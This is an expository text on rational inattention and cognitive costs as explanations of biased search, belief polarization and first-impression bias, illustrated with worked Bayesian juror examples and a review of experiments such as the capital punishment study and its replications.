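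Limits on reading had a larger effect in experiments that Fischer and colleagues published in 2005. In one, people who could choose as many articles as they liked slightly preferred opposing ones, while those with an upper limit preferred supporting ones by a standard deviation. In another, the preference for supporting articles under a limit was 2.22 standard deviations, but it disappeared when people had to do a mentally demanding task at the same time. If people had chosen supporting articles simply to avoid effort, the extra task should not have removed the preference. People seem to have needed enough attention to compare the articles before they showed the preference.

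People may also hear mostly from their own side without choosing to. In a 1965 review, Freedman and Sears argued that most people are surrounded mainly by information that supports their views. If so, a person who reads whatever is closest to hand will read mainly their own side, even without preferring it.

### Misreading a source

In the models above, people know which way their sources lean and correctly adjust for it. When the former prosecutor recommends conviction, the juror goes from 70% to only 88.6% sure of guilt because she knows that this adviser also recommends convicting 30% of innocent defendants. If she mistook the prosecutor for the neutral adviser, she would become 93% sure. She would cast the same vote but with too much confidence, and the cost of a second opinion wouldn't explain her mistake.

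The models explain biased search, but they don't explain why a juror would misread the ambiguous email, as someone in Rabin and Schrag's model might. Effort could still affect her interpretation if she examines unwelcome documents more closely than welcome ones, but then she is choosing how to examine evidence she already has rather than what to search for.

The experiment by Charness and colleagues suggests that biased search can occur without this kind of biased reading. Participants who always chose the like-minded adviser formed the least accurate beliefs of any group. Yet, like the other groups, they gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them relative to advice that supported them.

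## Belief polarization from the same evidence

People who consult different sources can disagree because they have learned different things. Belief polarization is harder to explain because both people are given the same evidence. If they both read all of it, Bayes' rule would move their beliefs in the same direction, so the cognitive-cost explanation has to show why they read different parts.

### Moving apart and moving in opposite directions

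In polarization, two people's beliefs move in opposite directions and the gap between them widens. Either change can occur without the other. Vaccari (2024), in *Belief patterns with information processing*, calls the movement in opposite directions "inverse updating" and the widening gap "diverging attitudes". The two occur together only in the bottom right of this table.

| | The gap narrows | The gap widens |
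|---|---|---|
| Same direction | 70% to 78%, and 30% to 72% | 50% to 91%, and 1% to 9% |
| Opposite directions | 70% to 60%, and 30% to 40% | 70% to 93%, and 30% to 7% |

A survey that finds a wider gap between two groups is evidence of polarization only if it also shows that the groups moved in opposite directions.

### Two readers and one file

Halpern and Pass sketch how a stopping threshold can polarize two people who disagree about a question such as whether O. J. Simpson was guilty. They give no numbers, so this example uses those of the guessing game. Suppose each document in a case file is right 70% of the time and costs 0.02 to read, so a reader should stop once she is 92.7% sure. One juror, the believer, starts out 70% sure of guilt, and another, the doubter, starts out 30% sure. Their file has two documents for guilt followed by four for innocence.

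| Document | Believer's probability of guilt | Doubter's probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 30% |
| For guilt | 84.5% | 50% |
| For guilt | 92.7%, and she stops | 70% |
| For innocence | – | 50% |
| For innocence | – | 30% |
| For innocence | – | 15.5% |
| For innocence | – | 7.3% |

Both jurors updated correctly on everything they read, but the believer is nearly certain of guilt and the other juror of innocence. If the believer had read the whole file, she would have ended at a 30% probability of guilt, and both jurors would have favoured innocence.

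Halpern and Pass describe two people whose initial beliefs differ only slightly, and such a difference can be enough to produce polarization. Suppose the threshold is 92.7% and a third juror starts out 69% sure of guilt. After two documents for guilt she is 92.4% sure, so she keeps reading, and she finishes the file at 29%. The one-point difference between her and another juror has grown to about 64 points.

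The result also depends on the order of the documents in the file. If the four documents for innocence came first, the believer and the doubter would both stop at 7.3%. Polarization in this model results from first-impression bias in two people who need different amounts of evidence to reach their thresholds.

Polarization is also fairly uncommon in this example. If the file is long enough for both jurors to reach a threshold, they both reach the right verdict 82% of the time, both reach the wrong one 3% of the time, and polarize the remaining 15% of the time. Since they always start on opposite sides, reading usually ends their disagreement even though both stop early.

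### Paying for a second look

Vaccari's model has only two clues. The first takes no effort to process, like a headline, and the second takes some, like the article underneath. In his example, the first clue is right 3/5 of the time and the second 4/5 of the time. A right verdict is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and the effort of processing the second clue subtracts 0.1.

Suppose the free clue points to guilt. The believer's probability of guilt rises from 70% to 78%, and the doubter's from 30% to 39%. Either could now take in the costly clue and follow it, which would make them right 80% of the time. The believer is already 78% sure of her verdict, so this would raise her chance of being right by only 0.02. The doubter is 61% sure of innocence, so it would raise his by 0.19. Only he takes it in, and if it points to innocence, his probability of guilt drops to 14%. The believer's stays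 at 78%, although the same clue would have lowered it to 47%.

These are the results for all four combinations of clues.

| Free clue | Costly clue | Believer ends at | Doubter ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt | Guilt | 78% | 72% |
| Guilt | Innocence | 78% | 14% |
| Innocence | Guilt | 86% | 22% |
| Innocence | Innocence | 28% | 22% |

The jurors polarize whenever the clues disagree. Vaccari proves that polarization in this model also requires one person to use the costly clue and the other not to. The clue's cost must therefore lie between its values to the two people, which are 0.02 and 0.19 here. The person who uses it must be the one whose view the free clue contradicted. The costly clue must also be more accurate than the free one. Otherwise it could at most cancel the free clue's effect, which would return that person to their starting belief but not move them past it.

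Vaccari shows that the probability of polarization can't exceed one half, because two clues that are each right more often than not will agree more often than not. In the example, they disagree with probability 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44, whichever verdict is right. Vaccari's formula allows a probability of exactly one half because it treats the clues as unrelated. But both clues depend on the truth, so the actual probability is always below one half.

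Vaccari shows that if the costly clue is the better one, then for anyone who is less than certain, there is a cost and another person's starting belief that could lead the two to polarize.

The model also explains why people might check unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence. When the second clue has a cognitive cost of 0.1, it is worth looking at only if the free clue leaves a person less than 70% sure of their verdict. A free clue for guilt makes the believer surer, so she stops. A free clue for innocence leaves her only 61% sure of guilt, so she looks again. She does so because the contrary evidence has made a second look more likely to change her vote, not because she is trying to protect her opinion. Someone who starts out more than 86% sure of either verdict never takes a second look, however low the cost, because it could never change their vote.

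An observer who assumed that the believer had taken in both clues would misjudge her. When the free clue points to guilt and the costly one to innocence, she would seem to have confirmation bias, because she is 78% confident of guilt when the two clues together justify only 47%. When both point to guilt, she would seem slow to respond, because she is still at 78% when the clues justify 93%.

### Looking for flaws

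In Vaccari's model, people who take a second look get one more clue of known quality. But when people examine a real study closely, they may find a flaw in its method or think of another explanation for its results. In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Kelly asks whether it can be reasonable to examine mainly the evidence one dislikes this closely.

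Kelly imagines Socrates trying to persuade Cebes that people have immortal souls. Cebes could reject the argument simply because he thinks its conclusion is false, which Kelly considers dogmatic. Or his disbelief could lead him to examine the argument more carefully and find that it uses a word in two different senses. Kelly accepts this second way of rejecting the argument, because the flaw would be just as good a reason if a believer in immortality had found it.

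Prior beliefs can also affect how hard people look for explanations. Suppose a state with the death penalty has a lower murder rate than a neighbouring state without it. Someone who thinks the death penalty deters murder already has an explanation and may look no further. Someone who doubts it is more likely to search for another cause. If that person finds a plausible one, the difference in murder rates gives them less reason to believe in deterrence.

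Noticing flaws only in evidence they dislike can polarize two people, even if both correctly weigh what they have noticed. Suppose there is one study on each side, and each seems to favour its own conclusion by 3 to 1. Each also has a flaw that reduces this to 1.2 to 1, but readers find the flaw only in the study they dislike. The believer's odds then rise by a factor of 3/1.2 = 2.5, which takes her from 70% to 85%, while the doubter's odds fall by the same factor, which takes him from 30% to 15%.

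According to Kelly, how long to spend examining an argument is a practical question, and the answer may depend on whether one has a flight to catch. How confident to be is a different kind of question, and its answer depends on the evidence one has. The cost explanation separates the two questions in the same way.

One objection is that this makes beliefs depend on the order of the evidence. Someone who reads one study first, whether it is the one for deterrence or the one against, will examine the other more closely. Kelly replies that people who read the studies in different orders end up with the same data but different evidence in a broader sense, which includes the rival explanations they have thought of. Two people with the same evidence in this broader sense should hold the same belief, whatever order they got it in.

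Kelly's defence fully covers only people who don't know that they examine unwelcome evidence more closely. Suppose a friend tells you every bad thing about Leopold and hides the good things. It is reasonable to think badly of Leopold until you find out that your friend has been selective. In the same way, Kelly argues, people who learn that they look harder for flaws in unwelcome evidence should become less confident in the beliefs this habit has favoured.

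That seriously restricts the cost explanation. A reader who deliberately saves effort by not checking a welcome study knows she hasn't checked it. If she expects it to have a flaw as bad as the one she found in the other study, the two studies cancel out and she should return to 70%. Vaccari's believer meets this requirement, because her 78% already allows for the chance that the unread clue points to innocence.

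### What readers can't foresee

Bayes' rule limits every explanation of this kind. By a person's own lights, the average of the beliefs they might end up with must equal the belief they have now. The reason is a short sum over all the possible findings:

Σ Pr(finding) × Pr(guilt given finding) = Σ Pr(guilt and finding) = Pr(guilt)

In Vaccari's example, the believer can work out her prospects before she sees either clue. She has a 54% chance of ending at 78%, a 26% chance of ending at 86% and a 20% chance of ending at 28%. The average is

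0.54 × 0.778 + 0.26 × 0.862 + 0.20 × 0.280 = 0.70

She has an 80% chance of becoming surer of guilt, but the smaller chance of a large fall keeps her confidence the same on average. If she could foresee that reading would make her surer on average, she should already be surer. She can choose what to read in a way that changes how likely she is to become more confident, but she can't plan to raise her average confidence.

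Someone who knows whether the defendant is guilty can better predict how the jurors' beliefs will change. If he is innocent, the believer's estimate of the probability of guilt falls on average from 70% to 55%, and the doubter's from 30% to 24%. If he is guilty, their estimates rise on average to 76% and 45%. Both jurors move towards the truth on average, even though they polarize 44% of the time.

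This holds whenever there are only two hypotheses and people interpret the evidence correctly, because the findings that raise a hypothesis's probability are the ones that turn up more often when it is true. Two such people can polarize by chance if they get a misleading run of evidence, but even someone who knows the truth can't predict that, on average, they will move in opposite directions. The clusters of opinion in Nimark and Sundaresan's model also arise by chance.

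### Drift that an outsider can predict

With three or more possibilities, an outsider can predict polarization even between people with the same starting beliefs. In the model of Novák and colleagues, for example, a new policy is equally likely to be worth 0, 5 or 10, and its true value is 5. Alice's present situation is worth 4 and Bob's is worth 6. Each learns only whether the policy is better than what they have, so Alice's estimate of its value rises from 5 to 7.5 and Bob's falls from 5 to 2.5.

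Neither Alice nor Bob could have foreseen this. Alice had a 2/3 chance of ending at 7.5 and a 1/3 chance of ending at zero, so her expected final estimate was 5, as was Bob's. But anyone who knew that the policy was worth 5 could have predicted exactly how their estimates would change. The estimates moved apart because each person ruled out a different alternative, but both people became surer of the truth, since each now gives the value 5 a probability of one half instead of one third.

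Novák and colleagues prove a more general result for people who can design any signal, at a cognitive cost proportional to the expected fall in entropy. On average, a person's estimate of the policy's value rises if the policy is truly better than their present situation and falls if it is worse. Two people who start with the same estimate will therefore polarize on average if the policy's true value lies between the values of their present situations.

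This can lead to mistakes when a new choice comes up. In another example, Alice and Bob have reached the same two estimates as before, this time of a new phone. A second phone then appears, which can't be worth more than 7 and is in fact worth 7. Bob finds this out and buys it. Alice still prefers the first phone because she values it at 7.5, more than the second could be worth. She had learned enough for her first decision, but the resulting estimate misled her in the second.

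To test the theory, Novák and colleagues had 85 people choose between a ball of known value and a ball of unknown colour. The unknown ball was equally likely to be red, yellow or blue, worth 10, 50 or 80 points. Each point gave a 1% chance of winning $15. The known ball was worth either 30 or 65 points. Before choosing, participants picked one of two advisers who could tell them something about the colour.

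Participants mainly need to know whether the other ball is red when the known ball is worth 30 points, and whether it is blue when the known ball is worth 65. Suppose the other ball is yellow and the advisers are perfectly reliable. Someone who learns that it isn't red should raise their estimate of its value from 47 points to 65, while someone who learns that it isn't blue should lower theirs to 30.

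The advisers in the main task were less reliable than this, but the same reasoning applied. In 11 pairs of rounds, changing the value of the known ball should have reversed the choice of adviser. Participants chose the adviser suited to the low value 66% of the time when the value was low and 30% when it was high. The beliefs they said they would hold after each piece of advice were close to what Bayes' rule requires. From these choices and beliefs, Novák and colleagues calculated that polarization was 32% as large as predicted. They attribute much of the shortfall to participants' preference for advisers who gave simple or certain answers.

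The result supports the idea that people choose information to suit the decision they face. It gives less support to the idea that processing costs keep people in disagreement, because participants paid nothing for advice and could hear only one adviser. The polarization was also calculated by comparing the same participants under two values of the known ball, so it doesn't show two people's beliefs diverging as they talk or read.

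### The capital punishment study

*Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) looked for polarization in students' views on the death penalty. Guess and Coppock repeated the study in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2018), and their online appendix describes the original in detail.

Lord and colleagues surveyed 151 Stanford students and selected 24 firm supporters of capital punishment and 24 firm opponents. Each student read about two invented studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. For each study, students first saw a card with the results and rated how much their views had changed. They then read about the methods and the criticisms, judged the quality of the study, wrote an essay explaining their judgment, and again rated how much their views had changed.

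Supporters thought the study for deterrence was better conducted, and opponents thought the one against it was. On a scale from −8 to 8, the average changes they reported in their attitude to capital punishment were as follows.

| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Results of the study for deterrence | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Results of the study against deterrence | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Details of the study for deterrence | +0.8 | −0.9 |
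| Details of the study against deterrence | +0.7 | −0.8 |

After seeing only the results, both groups moved towards each study's findings. After reading the details, each group reported moving towards its own side, whichever study it had read. By the end, supporters said they had become 1.5 points more favourable to capital punishment, and opponents said they had become 1.7 points less favourable.

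### How common polarization is

Later researchers questioned whether the students' attitudes had really changed in this way, because Lord and colleagues asked students how much their views had changed instead of comparing their views measured before and after. A supporter who has just criticized a study that contradicts her view may say she is now more in favour just to show which side she is on.

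Whether studies find polarization seems to depend heavily on how they measure attitude change. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, found polarization in self-reported changes in attitudes toward capital punishment. But according to Guess and Coppock's appendix, no replication that compared attitudes before and after has found it. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, counted only shifts from a moderate view to an extreme one as genuine polarization, excluding shifts from neutral to moderate. They found that it occurred, but infrequently.

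Guess and Coppock reproduced the original result but also cast doubt on it. They gave 118 people the same mixture of evidence, with updated dates and charts. Supporters of capital punishment reported that their attitudes had moved 2.6 points towards it, and opponents reported moving 3.1 points away from it. But these 118 people were one group in a larger experiment that randomly varied the evidence. Other groups read two studies for deterrence, two against it, two inconclusive studies, or one inconclusive study and one for or against deterrence.

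The original study had no such comparison groups, and adding them changed the conclusion. Among both supporters and opponents, people who read two studies for deterrence rated their belief in it about one point higher, on a seven-point scale, than people who read two against it. Mixed evidence didn't polarize the two camps either. In both, people who read one study on each side rated their belief about 0.3 points higher than people who read two inconclusive studies, though the difference was statistically significant only among opponents.

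Attitudes to capital punishment itself moved in the direction of the evidence among both supporters and opponents, but less evenly. Based on the corrected figures in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, the difference in attitude between people who read two studies against deterrence and people who read two for it was 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents.

Guess and Coppock ran similar experiments on gun control, with 2,122 people, and on the minimum wage, with 1,169. Across all three experiments, 23 of their 24 main estimates were in the direction of the evidence, and 11 were statistically significant. The minimum wage experiment had one sign of polarization. Opinions were more spread out among people who watched one pair of opposing videos than among people who watched neutral ones. But this could also have happened if everyone moved with the evidence, some further than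 others.

Guess and Coppock point out that averages can also hide a minority who move the other way. They cite two studies, from 2014 and 2015, in which correcting a myth about vaccines made people who were already wary of vaccines less willing to get vaccinated. But Wood and Porter tried 36 versions of a well-known experiment in which corrections had seemed to strengthen political misperceptions, and found that effect in only one. Polarization can evidently happen, but the research doesn't support treating it as the usual response to mixed evidence.

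### Whether cost explains the study

Stopping early doesn't explain Lord and colleagues' findings well. They gave the students both studies and asked questions about each, so the students couldn't save much effort by ignoring one. Halpern and Pass's believer polarizes because she reads less than the doubter, but in the original results, the two groups reported moving furthest apart after reading the details.

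The effort of looking for flaws is a better candidate. Both studies came with criticisms, and a student could accept a welcome result without thinking hard about them. Kelly cites the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, who noted that the students recognized hostile findings as hostile, examined them carefully and made criticisms that were "largely appropriate". This is how Kelly and Vaccari would expect a careful reader to treat unwelcome evidence. The timing is less clear in Guess and Coppock's replication, where participants already reported moving about three points in each direction after seeing only the results, and reading the details did not move them further.

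The students' incentives are another difficulty for this explanation. In Vaccari's model, people examine unwelcome evidence because doing so might change a choice that matters to them. The students had no verdict to give and earned nothing for being right about deterrence. If accuracy didn't matter to them, they had no reason to put effort into checking either study. To explain why they examined one more closely than the other, we need to assume that they cared about the truth for its own sake or wanted to defend their views.

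One could tell these motives apart by looking at how often close scrutiny changes people's minds. In Vaccari's example, when the free clue points to innocence and the believer looks again, there is a 43% chance that the second clue also points to innocence and lowers her belief to 28%. She looks again because the second clue might change her vote. If people scrutinized unwelcome studies on many subjects and almost always became surer of their original view, they could predict that result, and a processing cost could not explain why they failed to allow for it.

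## What happens when costs or stakes change

If cognitive costs cause the three biases, then making evidence easier to process or raising the reward for a right answer should weaken them. In the guessing game, halving the cost of a signal has the same effect on when the reader should stop as doubling the prize. Suppose signals are right 70% of the time and cost 0.02 each. Multiplying the prize by 100 raises the lead at which she should stop from three to nine. She then reads 22.5 signals on average instead of 6.4, and her chance of a wrong guess falls from 7.3% to about 0.05%. If a bias stays just as strong when the stakes are 100 times higher, either it has another cause or extra effort does little to improve people's answers.

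### Evidence with a stated price

Researchers can't easily measure how much effort a document takes to read. Some experiments avoid this problem by using evidence that almost anyone can understand at a glance and making people give something up to see it. In a 1966 experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Ward Edwards, people could either bet on which of two lights would come on, without seeing the result, or watch the lights and win nothing. They made this choice on each trial, and they watched more often than the best strategy required.

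In *Information sampling behavior with explicit sampling costs*, Juni, Gureckis and Maloney (2016) rewarded people for touching a hidden circle on a screen. Before each attempt, people could buy dots scattered at random around the circle's centre to get a better idea of where to touch. *Costly information sampling* (2019), a summary of a project with a similar pointing task, reports that people adapted correctly to changes in cost, but that almost all of them bought too much information. A hidden processing cost can't explain the overbuying, because it would have made people buy less.

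In *Learning to hesitate*, Descamps, Massoni and Page (2019) tested the guessing game itself with 162 students in Australia. Students guessed which of two urns a computer had chosen. One urn held six white balls and four black ones, and the other held the reverse. A new ball appeared every two seconds until the student stopped and guessed. A right guess earned A$20, and each ball cost A$0.10, A$0.50 or A$1, depending on the student's group. Each student played 80 rounds, one of which counted for payment.

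| Price per ball | Best lead at which to stop | Average lead when students stopped | Best average number of balls | Average number students saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A$0.10 | 5 | 2.9 | 19.1 | 9.4 |
| A$0.50 | 2 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 6.6 |
| A$1.00 | 1 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 4.2 |

Students looked at more balls when balls were cheaper, as the cost explanation predicts, but the increase was far too small. Cutting the price by nine-tenths should have made them look at 19 times as many balls, but they looked at just over twice as many. They lost between 10% and 25% of what they could have earned through these mistakes. The formula used earlier for the guessing game gives a best lead of six in the cheapest group, which takes about 25 balls on average to reach, so those students may have stopped even further short of the optimum.

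Watching the balls takes time and attention, which could explain why students who paid the least per ball stopped early. If each ball had a hidden cost of 20 cents on top of its 10-cent price, the best place to stop would be a lead of three, which is close to where they stopped. But the same hidden cost would make it even harder to explain why students in the other two groups looked at too many balls. Risk aversion doesn't explain the pattern well either. Students who were neutral about risk in a separate test stopped at exactly the right ball in only 6% of rounds, about as often as everyone else.

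In the published version of the paper, Descamps, Massoni and Page (2021) show that random errors in judging whether to continue could lead people to see too many balls in some cases and too few in others. When the best plan is to stop after one ball, most errors lead a person to see too many. When the best plan takes about 19 balls, there are many chances to stop too soon. Someone with a 10% chance of wrongly stopping after each ball has only a 15% chance of getting past the eighteenth.

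With practice, students in the two groups where evidence cost more came closer to the best strategy. Those in the group where it cost least did not improve, even after 80 rounds with feedback. This is a problem for the claim that people stop reading at a sensible point, because stopping early is hardest to justify when evidence is cheap.

### When effort is the only price

In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2017) showed people a screen of red and blue balls and offered them options whose payoffs depended on how many balls were red. The experiment had no charge for information and no time limit, so anyone willing to count could always find the best option. People often chose wrongly, which suggests that they found counting too much effort.

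One of the four experiments tested whether people decide how much attention to pay or see the screen with a fixed amount of error. Suppose the screen shows red and blue balls, and either color is equally likely to be in the majority. A safe option pays 50 either way, and a second option pays 40 if red is in the majority and 55 if blue is. Counting the balls raises the expected payoff by only 2.5, so a person may take the safe option without counting. If a third option is added that pays 100 for red and nothing for blue, counting raises the expected payoff by 27.5. A person who counts and finds that blue is in the majority will then choose the second option, which they may have ignored before.

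Dean and Neligh found that adding an option could make people choose an existing one more often. This is expected if people look harder when there is more to gain, but if attention were fixed, a new option could only draw choices away from the old ones. In another experiment, Dean and Neligh varied the reward for a right answer. The choices of 81% of participants did not significantly conflict with the idea that people weigh the benefit of attention against some cost.

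The standard entropy cost fitted less well. Under that cost, doubling the prize squares the odds that a person is right. Someone who was right with odds of 8 to 1, or 89% of the time, should improve to 64 to 1, or 98.5%. Participants typically improved by less than the model predicted. The model also predicts that people do equally well whenever the payoffs are the same, even if one screen is nearly half red and another is almost entirely red. In practice, performance depended on how hard the screens were to tell apart, though the model did reasonably well when participants had to recognize letters instead of count balls.

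These results support the general claim that attention responds to incentives, but leave open how strongly. The support comes partly from the general model's flexibility. Dean and Neligh let the data determine the cost of each way of looking at the screen, so many patterns of behaviour are consistent with some cost.

### Making the same evidence harder to process

The other way to test the cost explanation is to keep the evidence the same but make it harder to take in. Henckel, Menzies and colleagues did this with 245 students in *Belief adjustment* (2021). The students watched eight balls drawn one at a time from one of two urns, without knowing which. The first urn was 70% white and 30% orange, and the second was the reverse. After each ball, students stated the probability that it came from the first urn. Each ball gives some evidence about the urn, so someone using Bayes' rule would change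 their answer every time.

Students had 49 opportunities to change an answer they had already given. In the basic version, they left it unchanged 18.7 times on average. The average was 22.8 in a harder version, where they had to work out each ball's colour by checking whether a sum of three three-digit numbers was correct. It was 27.0 in a third version, where the colours were easy to see but students could also spend time counting the 1s in a grid of digits, which earned them nothing.

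The sums fit the cost explanation well because they made each signal harder to read. The counting task fits less well, since students could ignore it without losing anything and it made the balls no harder to process. It still seems to have reduced their attention to the balls, even though it gave them no financial reason to look away.

Very small cognitive costs could explain much of this reluctance to update. Students could earn up to £18 from the main task, but only one of their 56 answers counted. Suppose a student has said 78% and then sees an orange ball, which should bring the answer down to 60%. Under the payment rule, leaving it at 78% loses an expected 58 pence if that answer counts. After allowing for the chance that it doesn't, the expected loss is about one penny, and a student could reasonably decide that this is too little to justify checking a sum.

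Unlike Halpern and Pass's reader, these students hadn't stopped for good. They were more likely to change their answer as evidence against it built up, and when they did, they moved about 80% as far as Bayes' rule required. The students who changed their answers least often tended to make fuller corrections. Some of what looks like ignoring late evidence may therefore be a delay in responding to it.

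### Guessing ages from photographs

Bosch-Rosa, Bulutay and Kassner (2026), in *Overprecision and (Ir)rational Inattention*, varied how much effort reading took and how confident people were in their existing beliefs. They showed 1,200 adults in Germany ten group photographs. Participants estimated the average age of the people in each picture and how far off their estimate was likely to be. For the last five pictures, they then saw the true ages of fifteen of the people and could revise their estimate. For half of the participants, the fifteen ages were scattered among 85 irrelevant words.

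The main measure was the weight participants gave to the new evidence. Someone who first guesses 50, sees ages that average 40, and revises their estimate to 44 has moved six-tenths of the way, a weight of 0.6. Among people who received no feedback on their confidence, the average weight was 0.595 when they saw only the ages. The irrelevant words reduced it by 0.138. Since the same ages appeared in the same positions on both screens, this is good evidence that people give new information less weight when it is harder to read.

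The words also added one to two seconds to the roughly ten that a typical participant spent on the plain screen. Final estimates were still about half a year less accurate on the cluttered screen. People put in some extra effort and accepted some loss of accuracy, as one would expect if they were weighing effort against accuracy.

Most participants were also too sure of their first estimates. For the Solvay picture, they expected to be wrong by about 5 years but were wrong by about 11. After the first five pictures, Bosch-Rosa and colleagues told a random two-thirds of participants whether most of their estimates had been further from the truth than they expected, or closer. This feedback raised the weight that overconfident people gave to new evidence by 0.065, but had no clear effect on underconfident people.

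The 0.065 estimate is less secure than the effect of the clutter. The study's pre-registration, *Irrational Inattention* (2023), specified one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. The estimate passes a one-tailed test but would miss the usual 5% threshold in a two-tailed test. With controls for participants' backgrounds, it rises to 0.075 and would pass both tests.

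Bosch-Rosa and colleagues also predicted that overconfidence would make people more sensitive to the effort of reading. If so, the irrelevant words should have had less effect on overconfident people who had received feedback. The pre-registered test showed no such difference. The feedback may have hidden the effect by also making people think the task was harder. In a later analysis, the most overconfident participants did respond less to the evidence when it was cluttered. But the researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and they measured overconfidence after giving the feedback, so it is weaker evidence than the original test.

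### Why higher stakes may not cure overconfidence

Bosch-Rosa and colleagues' model shows how overconfidence can turn rational inattention into a mistake. Let *V* be the variance a person attributes to their first estimate, which is larger when they are less sure of it. Let *N* be the variance of the error in the new evidence, *λ* the cost of attention and *φ* the importance of being accurate. The best weight to give the new evidence, as the person sees it, is

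*V* / (*V* + *N*) − *λ* / (2*φV*)

or zero if this is negative. The first term is the weight that Bayes' rule gives to evidence one has fully taken in. The second is the reduction due to the cost of attention.

Suppose *N* and the true value of *V* are both 4, and *φ* is 2. A calibrated person uses the true *V*. An overconfident person thinks their first estimate is twice as precise as it is, so they use a *V* of 2.

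| | Weight if calibrated | Weight if overconfident |
|---|---|---|
| Attention is free | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Cost of attention is 1 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Cost of attention is 2 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Cost is 2, but accuracy is 100 times as important | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Raising the stakes removes almost all the effect of attention costs, and the calibrated person then gives the evidence the right weight. The overconfident person is just as attentive but still gives the evidence a weight of only 0.33, because they think their first estimate deserves twice as much weight. At ordinary stakes, they also give the evidence too little attention, since they think they have less to learn. The table also shows the interaction the researchers looked for. Raising the cost from 1 to 2 reduces the weight given to the evidence by about 0.06 for the calibrated person and about 0.13 for the overconfident person.

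The experiment didn't test this prediction about stakes, because everyone had the same incentive, a 5% chance of being eligible for a €10 bonus that depended on accuracy. The model assumes that overconfidence is fixed. But a person with a lot to lose might question how good their first estimate was, and higher stakes could then help.

### A month's income for a right answer

In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) gave 1,236 university students in Nairobi problems that people often get wrong, and varied the stakes by a factor of 100. Some students could earn a bonus of $1.30 and others $130, which was more than the median student's monthly income.

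One problem tested whether people neglect base rates. Students were told that 1% of women have breast cancer and how accurate a mammogram is, then estimated how likely a woman with a positive result was to have cancer. The right answer was about 8%, but people usually give a much higher one. Students also did the Wason selection task and two questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose obvious answers are wrong. The base-rate problem and the Wason task each had an abstract version and a more familiar one.

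| Problem | Right answers with the small bonus | Change with the large bonus, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 38% | +9.9 |
| Base rates, abstract | 11% | −2.7 |
| Base rates, familiar | 25% | +7.5 |
| Wason task, abstract | 19% | −4.8 |
| Wason task, familiar | 59% | +2.8 |

Only the improvement on the Cognitive Reflection Test was statistically significant. In a sixth task, students estimated quantities after seeing a random number, and their estimates moved about half a point for each point of that number, whichever bonus they could earn. The large bonus did make students try harder, as they spent 39% longer on the problems. But 68 researchers and Harvard students had overestimated how much the large bonus would help, forecasting that it would improve performance by about 25%.

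Enke and colleagues conclude that these results cast doubt on rational inattention as an explanation of such biases. That conclusion is fair for these problems, but a person who weighs costs sensibly will think harder only if thinking helps. Within each group, spending an extra minute on a problem was associated with only about a one-percentage-point higher chance of solving it. Many students may have lacked a method for solving the problems, in which case more time would have helped little.

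Even so, a student who could gain one percentage point per minute had good reason to continue. Only one of the two bonus questions counted, so each extra minute would have been worth about 65 cents. At that rate, a student would earn the median monthly income in about three hours. Yet nobody used all the time available. The students may not have realized that thinking longer could help, or the link between time and accuracy may not have been causal.

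Many also thought they already had the right answer. Their average confidence in their Wason answers was 6.2 on a scale from 0 to 7, but only 14% of answers to the abstract version and 57% of answers to the familiar version were right. People who are nearly certain see little to gain from checking, even for a month's income. These students resemble the overconfident person in Bosch-Rosa and colleagues' model, except that they were too sure of their reasoning rather than of an earlier estimate.

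The result is weaker evidence against Halpern and Pass's explanation of first-impression bias. Every student had all the relevant information on the screen, and the difficulty was knowing how to use it. In the guessing game, the reader already knows how to use each signal and can reliably get more signals with extra effort. The earlier experiments on accountability suggest that higher stakes can weaken primacy.

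### More attention and more division in politics

In *Political Rational Inattention*, Goldstein, Lagziel and Raveh (2025) report that more attentive people disagree more about American politics. We would expect the opposite if costs keep people from learning what would bring them together. They used national election surveys in which people predicted who would win the presidency. As a sign of attention, they counted how often each state's average prediction moved towards the eventual winner as the election approached. In the average state, 58% of changes were towards the winner.

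The study then compared this measure of a state's political attention with how warmly about 19,000 people felt towards the two main parties between 1980 and 2020. A person who feels much warmer towards one party than the other counts as more polarized. An increase of one standard deviation in a state's political attention was associated with about 6% to 7% more polarization, mostly because people felt warmer towards their own party.

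Goldstein and colleagues explain this with a model in which people update correctly but each gets information from a source that slants its coverage of many issues to suit a political agenda. The more attention people have to spare, the more of their source's messages they take in, and the small shifts in their beliefs add up. Two people who start out alike but follow opposing sources can therefore move further apart as they become more attentive. Lowering the cost of information wouldn't bring them together unless they also changed sources.

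The data can't show that attention caused the polarization, because strong feelings about the parties may make people follow an election more closely. To address this, Goldstein and colleagues also used having any opinion on laws protecting gay people from discrimination as a stand-in for attention. They assume that having such an opinion, for or against, is related to polarization only through attention. That is hard to accept, since people with firm opinions on one contested issue may well have firm opinions about the parties too.

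### Which biases these studies measured

Most of these studies measured how much evidence people gathered or how much they changed their views in response to it. The results are evidence about whether people respond to costs, but only indirect evidence about the three biases.

| Study | What varied | What the researchers measured | Closest of the three biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juni and colleagues | Price of a clue | Clues bought | None |
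| Descamps and colleagues | Price of a ball | Balls seen before guessing | None |
| Dean and Neligh | Rewards, options and starting odds | Choices on each kind of screen | None |
| Henckel and colleagues | Difficulty and distraction | How often and how far beliefs moved | First-impression bias, loosely |
| Bosch-Rosa and colleagues | Clutter and feedback | Weight given to new evidence | First-impression bias, loosely |
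| Enke and colleagues | Size of the bonus | Four other kinds of error | None |
| Goldstein and colleagues | Attention across states and elections | Warmth towards the parties | Belief polarization, loosely |

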